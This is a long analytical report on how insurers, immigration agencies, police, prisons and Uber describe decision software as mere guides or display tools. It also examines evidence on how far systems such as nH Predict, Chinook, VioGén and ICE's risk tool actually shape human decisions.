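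Evidence that could answer the first of those questions now exists, though much of it is not public. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed an October 29, 2026 deadline for the two remaining original plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

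### Chinook

Canada's immigration department began building Chinook in Microsoft Excel in 2018 to help officers process visa, study permit and work permit applications, so "spreadsheet" is a literal description. The department told Parliament in 2022 that Chinook displays applicants' information more conveniently, uses no AI and contains no algorithm that makes decisions. It also said that an officer reviews and decides every application.

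Chinook takes data from the department's main case system and shows many applicants on one screen, one per row, so that officers don't have to click through slow pages. The department's own evidence in Federal Court showed that officers can also have it highlight risk indicators and particular words in an application. It also offers standard wording for a refusal, which the officer can edit and copy into the official record. The department did not keep the working spreadsheets, so an applicant who challenged a refusal could see the final notes but not the screen the officer had used.

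Immigration lawyers worried that this arrangement encouraged hurried refusals with stock reasons, and members of Parliament took up the issue while examining high refusal rates for students from African countries. The concern is reasonable, because stock reasons make refusing someone less work. But refusal rates can also rise for other reasons, such as changes in who applies or in officers' instructions. Similar refusal letters don't show that software chose the result, since officers used standard phrases long before Chinook.

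In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant argued that Chinook had produced the refusal of a work permit. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, and said its task was to judge whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not AI had been involved. The finding supports the department's claim about who decided in that case, but does not establish how much the highlighting and suggested wording influence officers in general. A court reviewing a single refusal would have little reason to investigate that.

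On this evidence, Chinook's official description is much more accurate than PxDx's. The term "display tool" omits the indicators and the refusal text, but nobody has shown that Chinook sorts applicants into approvals and refusals. Other organizations have used similar words about more powerful systems, but that is not evidence that Chinook has a large hidden role.

### What happens when the output changes

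One way to test these descriptions is to ask whether a different output from the system would change what happens to the same person. If it wouldn't, "database" or "spreadsheet" may be a good description. But if a different output could stop a payment or start an investigation, the description omits the most important part, which is the system's effect on that person.

According to Cigna's fact sheet on PxDx, a doctor whose claim Cigna has denied can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code, and Cigna then pays automatically. The patient and the treatment are the same, but the new code produces a match, so Cigna pays without making any new medical judgment.

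In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review, and it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. ProPublica obtained a presentation in which Cigna officials estimated that the addition would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna went on to add the test. Some of the tests patients received may well have been unnecessary, but the officials could forecast the denials from the change to the list, before any medical director had seen a claim.

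Applying the test to Lavender means asking what happened to a man in Gaza when his score rose above the threshold. According to the army, an analyst became more likely to study the intelligence about him, but the sources say he could become a target after a 20-second check. For Chinook, the department could give officers the same applications with and without the highlighted indicators and suggested refusal text, then compare the number of refusals.

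## Calling the system a guide in US health insurance

The word "guide" suggests advice that a person is free to reject. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, has said that nH Predict is "a guide" and is "not used to make coverage determinations", according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The software forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. Patients and their families are suing, and argue that staff had to follow the forecasts. Several people stand between an nH Predict forecast and a denial, so the software's functional role is harder to trace than that of Cigna's PxDx, where a failed match between two codes led almost directly to a denial.

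### Two decisions about one stay

Medicare covers Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now choose a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment per member and must cover at least the same basic services as traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare usually checks after treatment whether the care was necessary. Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve the care first. In 2022 they received more than 46 million such requests and refused about 7.4 percent in whole or in part, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

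Post-acute care is treatment after a hospital stay. Some patients get it at home, while others go to a skilled nursing facility for short-term nursing and therapy, an inpatient rehabilitation facility for more intensive therapy, or a long-term acute care hospital if they are still critically ill. In 2022, the average nursing facility stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. An insurer that receives a fixed payment per member saves money when patients recover at home, whether or not home is the right place for them.

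The insurer makes two decisions about a facility stay. It first decides whether to pay for admission (prior authorization). After the patient is admitted, it periodically decides whether to keep paying (continued-stay review). A forecast of the length of stay is mainly relevant to continued-stay review, but most of the public statistics concern admissions. People on both sides of the argument tend to conflate the two decisions.

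### What nH Predict forecasts

The contractor naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in May 2020, manages post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company told Becker's that the nH Predict tool takes account of a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily activities. It estimates the patient's length of stay, how much therapy they will need, how much function they may regain and how likely they are to return to the hospital, and it shows where similar patients went afterward.

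The exact method isn't public, but a simple example shows how forecasting from similar patients works. Suppose ten earlier patients similar to a new one stayed 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 30 days. A basic tool would forecast the average, 16.6 days. Four of the ten stayed longer than that, two of them by more than a week. A better method would make these errors smaller but wouldn't eliminate them. The past stays may also partly reflect what insurers were willing to pay for.

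Medicare covers a nursing facility stay if, among other things, the individual patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only in such a facility. An average can't show whether a particular patient meets these conditions, but it can help with planning. A family that expects a discharge in about two weeks has time to arrange home care or order safety equipment. UnitedHealth gives this as the tool's purpose, and there is no reason to doubt that people use it that way.

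### How a guide can become binding

*Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a February court filing, is UnitedHealth Group's fullest account of the process. Care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work with the patient and the facility. They may approve coverage but not deny it. A coordinator who can't determine that care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, who examines the patient's clinical information and decides. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

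According to the filing, coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary, a use that "guide" leaves out. UnitedHealth adds that the coordinator is ultimately responsible for the schedule and that federal law also requires periodic assessments.

Those dates matter because coverage can end at a review. For example, two patients might recover at the same pace and stop meeting Medicare's criteria on day 12. If the software forecasts 14 days for one and 20 for the other, and their coordinators schedule reviews to match, the first patient loses coverage six days before the second, even if a doctor judges both cases independently and correctly. The effect would be small if coordinators reviewed every patient weekly anyway, and large if they mostly waited for the forecast date. So even if it is true that nH Predict doesn't make coverage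 determinations, its forecast could still change how long the insurer pays.

Coordinators also control which cases reach a doctor. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and about 122 medical directors. A doctor can refuse to end coverage, but doesn't review a case if the coordinator approved more days. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the doctors hold the formal authority over denials, but the coordinators who select the cases hold some of the real authority. If coordinators have a reason to refer patients at about the forecast date, the forecast will influence denials even if no doctor looks at it.

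According to Hilton's account of 2023 reporting by the health news site STAT, the company set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days that nH Predict forecast. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the target applied to every patient, coordinators would have almost no discretion. An average across a caseload would let some patients stay longer than forecast if others left earlier, but coordinators would still have a strong reason to watch the forecast.

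In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the people suing UnitedHealth go further, alleging that the company did not let employees deviate from the tool's "recommendations" and disciplined or fired those who did. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this. If the allegation is true, "guide" is the wrong word. Even if only the target existed, the word is incomplete, because managers were measuring staff against advice that staff were supposedly free to ignore.

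One patient's record illustrates how a coverage decision could closely follow the forecast. The patient entered a skilled nursing facility on June 3, 2019, and a naviHealth document headed "nhPredict Outcome" projected a 16.6-day stay based on the experience of "similar patients". According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

The match is striking, but it is one case, and the attorney who gave it to the Senate subcommittee had reason to pick it. A doctor might have reviewed the file on day 17 and honestly found that the patient no longer qualified. The dates also suggest that the insurer was not UnitedHealthcare, because UnitedHealth's lawyers say naviHealth began working for its plans on July 1, 2019. The case is evidence about how naviHealth operated before UnitedHealth bought it. Showing a pattern would require forecast and denial dates for thousands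 of patients, including those who stayed well past the forecast.

### The Senate staff's documents

The Senate subcommittee opened its inquiry in May 2023 and obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report that followed in October 2024, so it reflects one party's view, though its figures come from the companies.

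UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Over the same period, its denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent.

Something clearly changed in how UnitedHealthcare handled these requests. Whether nH Predict changed it is much less clear, for several reasons.

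The figures measure refusals to admit patients, while the tool's best-documented use is in timing reviews of patients who are already in a facility. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also rose for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, and UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. The combined denial rate was 22.7 percent and the nursing facility rate was 12.6 percent, so the rate for the other facilities, taken together, must have been above 22.7 percent. If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, much of the overall increase occurred where the tool wasn't in use.

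The timing doesn't show whether nH Predict caused the rise in denials either. UnitedHealth says it first used the tool for its Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, so the "before" year includes six months of its use. The Senate staff emphasize the later transfer of post-acute care to naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare was planning in March 2021, and they call 2022 the first full year under naviHealth. The transfer fits the steepest part of the rise better, but naviHealth also brought its own reviewers, questionnaires and instructions, any of which could raise denials without the tool's forecasts. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because Medicare relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023.

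Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which the company stressed the high cost of those hospitals. The staff could not establish how much Humana used predictive software, and training alone might explain the increase. They acknowledged that they also could not tell whether software or human discretion had produced the denials in their data as a whole, but they found the data troubling either way.

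#### A model that could not deny anything

The documents contain better evidence about a different system, which UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021 and called the HCE Auto Authorization Model. It sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff needed to review, and its design did not let it refuse care. It weighed the requested service's existing denial rate, the potential for fraud and waste, and the labor that an automatic approval would save.

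Minutes from an April 2021 committee meeting recorded that initial testing had nevertheless produced "an increase in adverse determination rate", along with faster handling of cases. The minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence against the request that reviewers had missed the first time. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. The Senate staff note that the document shows clinicians denying more requests when they used the model, rather than the model issuing denials in their place.

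This is probably the most instructive finding in the report, even though it doesn't concern nH Predict. Insurers consistently told the subcommittee that their automation can only approve care and that doctors make the final denials. UnitedHealthcare's test shows that such a system can still raise the number of denials. The additional denials may have been correct, as the minutes imply, and the first reviewers careless. That would defend the model's accuracy, but its role in the decisions would be just as large.

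At the same April meeting, the committee considered Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, a tool that directs clinicians to important evidence in a patient's file. The minutes described it as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case" and recorded that it cut the average review by six to ten minutes. Clinicians who save that much time are presumably reading less of the file, or reading it in a different order, so what the tool highlights matters a good deal.

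#### The slide notes

One document does connect nH Predict with admissions. A January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation includes a diagram of a hypothetical patient's path from the hospital onward. According to notes typed under the diagram, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital, and then issues an authorization. Nobody has established who wrote the notes or for whom.

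UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee in October 2024 that the document was wrong to the extent that it suggested nH Predict made prior authorization decisions about admission. UnitedHealth's February 2026 filing makes the slide notes a little more credible, though their author may have been simplifying for an audience or describing a plan. UnitedHealth said there that coordinators have not used nH Predict "for any aspect" of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some aspect until then. It also said that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny admission.

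These statements are consistent if coordinators consulted the forecast and doctors did not. In that case, "determine" was too strong a word for the notes, and "error" somewhat understated what was wrong with them. What coordinators did with the forecast before May 2023 is still unknown. They could approve an admission themselves, so a forecast that favored home care might have affected whether they approved a request or sent it to a doctor.

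### What the overturned denials can show

In June 2026, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a study of requests for nursing facility admission. The 19 Medicare Advantage insurers it covered denied 12 percent of requests overall in June 2024, with rates ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent across insurers. naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent.

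Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials. The insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials, and 97 percent of those issued by naviHealth. The inspector general concluded that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and was concerned about patients who never appealed.

That conclusion is sound, but the figures again concern admission and provide very little evidence about nH Predict. UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using the tool for prior authorization 13 months before the month the inspector general studied. If so, its forecasts did not directly contribute to any of these denials.

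Reversals were also common outside naviHealth. The company handled half the requests and denied 14 percent of them, which works out to about 58 percent of all denials. If people appealed its denials as often as everyone else's, the other insurers and contractors must have had roughly 92 percent of their appealed denials reversed. That is close to naviHealth's 97 percent, so the reversals look more like a problem with first decisions across the industry than a special problem with one company's algorithm.

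The reversal rate is also seriously limited as a measure of wrong denials, because most denials are never appealed. At the inspector general's overall rates, patients appeal 180 of every 1,000 denials, and insurers reverse 171 of those and uphold 9. Nobody re-examines the other 820. The share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 17 percent, if all 820 were right, to 99 percent, if all 820 were wrong.

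People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true error rate well below 95 percent, although some are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. An earlier audit by the inspector general avoided this problem by examining a sample of denials directly. It found that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample came from 2019 and included all kinds of care, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2024 nursing facility data. Still, the gap between 13 and 95 percent is a good reason not to treat a reversal rate as an error rate.

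A reversal may happen because the provider sent more information with the appeal, even if the first reviewer made no mistake. UnitedHealthcare's internal emails suggest that this was an issue. In January 2023, a working group on naviHealth noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care and discussed, as one remedy, collecting adequate clinical information at the start.

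The same group also discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision early. The Senate staff suspected that the company was focusing on denials that people would contest, rather than on wrong denials in general. It is unclear from the emails which interpretation is right. But if an insurer took extra care only with people likely to appeal, its reversal rate would fall and become even less informative, because other people's denials would not change.

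The inspector general's findings suggest other causes worth investigating. Insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. The report and a companion study recommended that Medicare's administrators collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor involved. These data would show which contractor denied a request, but not whether a forecast played any part in the denial. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected the nursing facility report's three other recommendations.

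### The "90 percent error rate"

In September 2026, social media posts said that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that had a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, noted that the story was nearly three years old. The figure comes from the lawsuit, in which, according to Zachary (2026) in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, the plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of appealed claim denials and more than 80 percent of appealed prior authorization denials were reversed.

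So the 90 percent is a share of appealed denials and has the same problems as the inspector general's figure. The number of wrong denials could be large or fairly small. UnitedHealth also objected in its September 2026 answer that at least some of the plaintiffs' reversal data appears to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market. If so, the data includes insurers that may never have used nH Predict.

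Calling it the AI's error rate also assumes that nH Predict caused the reversed denials, which is what the lawsuit is about. The tool predicts a number of days, so its error would be the gap between that number and the days a patient turned out to need. Its predictions could be off by a week in most cases and cause no denials because staff ignored them, or be right on average and cause thousands because staff treated the average as a limit.

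### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken fractured a leg and an ankle in May 2022 and later went to a nursing facility. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth stopped covering his care there after about 19 days. The other plaintiffs describe denials after 8 to 19 days, and one patient received no coverage for post-acute care at all. This variation is equally consistent with denials based on individual forecasts and with individual medical reviews.

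In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on a similar promise.

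UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny nursing facility care to the named plaintiffs. The court refused. UnitedHealth then objected to many of the plaintiffs' document requests, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the objections in the March 2026 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*.

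| Subject | UnitedHealth had to produce | UnitedHealth could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals, its expected benefits and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions; the developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Handling of claims | Policies and training for nursing facilities since January 2017 | The same material for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals |
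| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to manage post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Records of government investigations into its use of AI in post-acute claims; its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |

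The plaintiffs' loss of access to the source code probably matters less than it seems. The code would help an expert judge whether the forecasts are any good, but the dispute is about what staff did with them. Targets, evaluations and disciplinary records are much more relevant to that question. Either side should be able to use them to show whether coordinators who let patients stay past the forecast received worse reviews.

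UnitedHealth's description of a doctor who alone denies coverage leaves out most of the people who take part. According to the order, the company objected to naming everyone involved in decisions to issue notices that coverage was ending, because they numbered in the thousands. Judge Elkins understood that total to include care coordinators as well as medical directors, though being involved may mean no more than referring a case or delivering a notice. The judge ordered the company to identify those involved for 300 members of the proposed class.

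The judge postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations until later in the case. Citing the Senate report, she wrote that UnitedHealth's denial rate had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. She included this to explain why documents from before July 2019 are relevant, and did not find that the tool caused the increase.

UnitedHealth's public position has not changed. After the order, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that qualified physicians make these decisions, "not AI", and called claims otherwise false. Optum also said that naviHealth is not generative AI, but that distinction does not affect how much a forecast influences a coordinator.

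UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages by February 2026. It got an extension to April 29 to produce the documents Judge Elkins had ordered, and then a second one in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). That summer, the plaintiffs argued in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members had overpaid for their plans, because their premiums paid for a human review they didn't get. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't second-guess prices a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs objected that the company had waited far too long to raise it.

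Judge Elkins allowed the new defense on September 1 and moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to October 14 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). When UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days later, the court had not yet certified a class, so the case still formally concerned only the named plaintiffs. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton has begun investigating whether UnitedHealth's care denials broke state consumer protection law, according to Pifer Parduhn's *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials* (2026).

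A verdict in the Minnesota case may not show how much nH Predict influences coverage. The contract promises that clinical staff and physicians will make coverage decisions. A court could rule for UnitedHealth if it found that a doctor read every file and made every denial, even if the forecast had determined the day the doctor opened the file.

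## Pointing to the person who signs the decision

Organizations often answer criticism of the decision software they use by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. UnitedHealth points to its physicians, and Canada's immigration department points to its visa officers. When asked in 2018 about a risk tool that no longer recommended release for anyone, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) replied that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers", according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*.

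The officer who signs a decision usually has formal authority over it, which is easy to prove because the officer's name is on the form. Whether the officer also has real authority depends on the conditions of the job.

### What the person needs

A person can decide a case only if they have time to examine it. A few seconds may be enough to check that a form is complete, but not to judge whether a violent husband will attack again.

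The person also needs information that the score doesn't already contain. An official who sees only the words "high risk" can't tell a good score from a bad one. The answers the software used help a little, since the official may notice a wrong entry. An interview or a full case file helps much more, because it may contain something the software didn't use.

An official has authority only if their decision takes effect when it differs from the software's. If a supervisor must approve every departure, and usually refuses, the official is only making a suggestion.

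Finally, the official must be able to disagree without facing too heavy a penalty. Discipline is the obvious penalty, and staff targets like the one reported at naviHealth can have a similar effect. Fear of blame is harder to see, and in detention decisions it mostly discourages release. An officer who releases a man against the software's advice may face repercussions, but one who detains a harmless man on that advice will probably never learn of the mistake.

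All four conditions have to hold together. For example, an official who has an hour per file also needs the authority to change the result, and 20 seconds is too little time to use that authority.

### Offices where staff rarely changed the result

Poland began profiling unemployed people by computer in 2014. A clerk at a job center interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2 percent of people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

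Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. This may be partly because the rules made changes difficult, as HIIG notes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many of the people profiled out of employment programs and left them with no right of appeal. The clerk was therefore almost the only check on the software.

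The override rate may understate how often clerks changed the result. One interview question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile for someone could have picked a different answer, and the software would then have produced the profile the clerk wanted, with no override to record.

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. It scores the risk of another attack, and the police choose protective measures linked to that risk level. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time. At the highest level, she gets an alarm button and the police track the aggressor, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

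VioGén's designers meant it to give recommendations, but officers keep its automatic score in 95 percent of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms. Eticas concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch traces the 95 percent figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe how officers work today.

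Eticas' conclusion is a little too strong, because officers also collect the information behind the score and choose among the measures. Officers raise the score in 5 percent of cases, and less often when they feel overworked, according to the text of the audit on the AI Incident Database. The low rate doesn't prove deference by itself. The link to workload is more telling, because workload shouldn't matter if officers were simply agreeing with good scores. But Eticas warned that its sample did not represent victims and lawyers in general.

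AlgorithmWatch mentions only that officers can increase the score. Such a limit makes sense for a system meant to protect people, since it stops an officer from lowering a high score. But a woman whose score is too low then depends entirely on an officer having the time and information to notice. She may not be able to object herself, because only 35 percent of the women in Eticas' research knew their score.

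Better evidence would have to come from the government. Eticas offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit from the inside several times from 2018 onward. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing, so Eticas worked from the outside. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, also reports that the government refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm and had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

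Prisons in Catalonia use a different tool, RisCanvi, to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The professionals who decide on parole don't have to agree with it, but their assessment seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, writes that it is "the centerpiece of the process" that leads to a parole petition, although it does not decide autonomously. That seems a fairer description than "support tool" or "the algorithm decides".

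Castillo Ocaranza also found that RisCanvi was about as accurate as human experts and tended to be more lenient. If so, staff who deferred to it more would probably support parole for more prisoners, which means a large functional role isn't always bad for the person scored.

Two audits of RisCanvi show where a human check could be useful. Eticas audited it from the outside using data from 2015, but the psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped develop the tool, objected that the algorithm had changed substantially since then. The Spanish firm Dribia, which had official data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, Euronews (2024) reports. However, the algorithm failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. The Catalan government told the newspaper Ara (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners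 involved in violent incidents*) that the tool is right 75 to 80 percent of the time and can give false negatives. Officials could correct for the tool's failure with violent young prisoners, but someone would first need to tell them what the audit found.

### The tool that stopped recommending release

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment helps officers decide whether to detain a person during immigration proceedings. It rates the person's danger to the public and likelihood of absconding as low, medium or high. Originally, it then recommended detention, bond or release, or referred the case to a supervisor.

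The tool recommended release in about 1,500 of more than 200,000 cases from July 2012 to December 2013, or 0.6 percent of the time, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). Officers often rejected those recommendations.

During the tool's first year, officers overrode nearly 22 percent of its recommendations. ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, and the rate fell to 7.6 percent. *The Human Factor*, a study of the tool, found that ICE had edited the scoring rules toward its officers' preference for detention. At least part of the drop may therefore have come from the new rules rather than from officers trusting the software more.

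ICE later removed two of the tool's possible answers. According to an analysis of ICE records by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), the tool stopped recommending bond around February 2015 and release around June 2017. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, the legal scholar David Hausman (2025) used the second change to measure the tool's influence. He compared decisions shortly before and after June 5, 2017, the day ICE changed the software. A gradual shift in policy or in who was arrested would not normally produce a sudden jump on that date.

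The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent, so about 50 more people in every 1,000 stayed in detention than under the old software. The tool now recommended detention in more than 9 of 10 cases, and officers overrode that advice only slightly more often than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release.

ICE's statement that officers always make the final decision was equally true before and after the software changed on June 5. Officers had the same formal authority, but the change kept many more people locked up.

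While the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that advice well over half the time, but they virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. Automation bias doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the officers did not defer to the tool in general. Hausman suggests that the pattern may reflect their lack of independence, since they answer to superiors in a way that judges do not. The software seems to have worked partly as an instruction from management. Hausman argues that an agency should announce such a policy change openly, whether or not it makes the change through software.

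The study can't show which part of the update mattered most. ICE also changed how the tool scored flight risk and made it refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so removing "release" may not account for the whole effect.

An agency can also detain almost everyone without much help from software. A lawsuit over the tool ended in a 2022 settlement that required ICE to make individual custody decisions in New York. In March 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody, a detention rate of 99.8 percent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). If the allegation is right, the settlement did not get officers to decide each case individually.

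### When disagreeing takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration action staff should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year seeking documents about it through freedom of information requests. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the group reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this pushes busy staff toward accepting recommendations.

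A simple calculation shows how a small amount of extra work could matter. Suppose an official thinks that wrongly accepting a recommendation is exactly as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and would spend 20 minutes to avoid either mistake. If both choices take the same effort, she rejects any recommendation that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose rejecting takes 5 extra minutes. If *p* is the probability she gives to the recommendation being wrong, she rejects it only when

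20*p* > 20(1 − *p*) + 5,

or when *p* is above 62.5 percent. If the explanation takes 15 minutes, the figure rises to 87.5 percent. She would then accept many recommendations that she believes are probably wrong, even though she has full authority to reject them and cares about getting the answer right.

The Home Office may have a good reason to ask for explanations, since they can reveal faults in the rules behind the recommendations. It could get the same benefit with less pressure on officials to accept recommendations by asking for a short reason whether they accept or reject one, or for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

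The Home Office disputes that IPIC decides anything. It told the UK's information regulator that the tool "provides recommendations only" and that staff "are encouraged to reject" those they find inappropriate. The department sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. An accepted recommendation takes effect only when an official enters the action in the main casework system. The Home Office also says that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on first, and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

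The ICO accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024) after reading the unredacted documents. That gives the account some support, since Privacy International had seen only redacted versions. But the ICO was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and had no reason to test how officials use the tool. The account also doesn't address the unequal effort. The lack of accept and reject targets is reassuring, but Privacy International was concerned about casework backlogs and targets generally, which would make the extra minutes hard to spare whatever officials decided in each case.

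The two sides also disagree about what the tool is used for. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens could stay in the UK after Brexit. The ICO did not agree that the training guide showed a wider use than the Home Office had described. Both could be partly right, because a recommendation to review someone's bail conditions next is a recommendation about bail conditions, even if it doesn't include what they should be.

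Rejection rates would help show how much the unequal effort matters. The Home Office could also remove the explanation requirement in a few randomly chosen offices and see whether staff there reject more recommendations.

### Uber's human reviewers in court

A Dutch court has examined a claim of human review in more detail. Drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to get their personal data and the reasoning behind decisions about them. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts, which left them without that work, and said its employees had reviewed those decisions. The case therefore depended on whether the decisions were "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

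In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of human review but found that Ola drivers had been subject to automated decisions under Article 22. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had made this finding about workers, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The finding gave the Ola drivers a right to demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

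In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the lower court's ruling on Uber's human review. According to a summary by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court, it found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated.

Uber's description of its process evidently did not persuade the judges, who had no evidence of what the reviewers had done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. If the team really decided such cases, it should have been able to produce some in which the driver's explanation changed the outcome.

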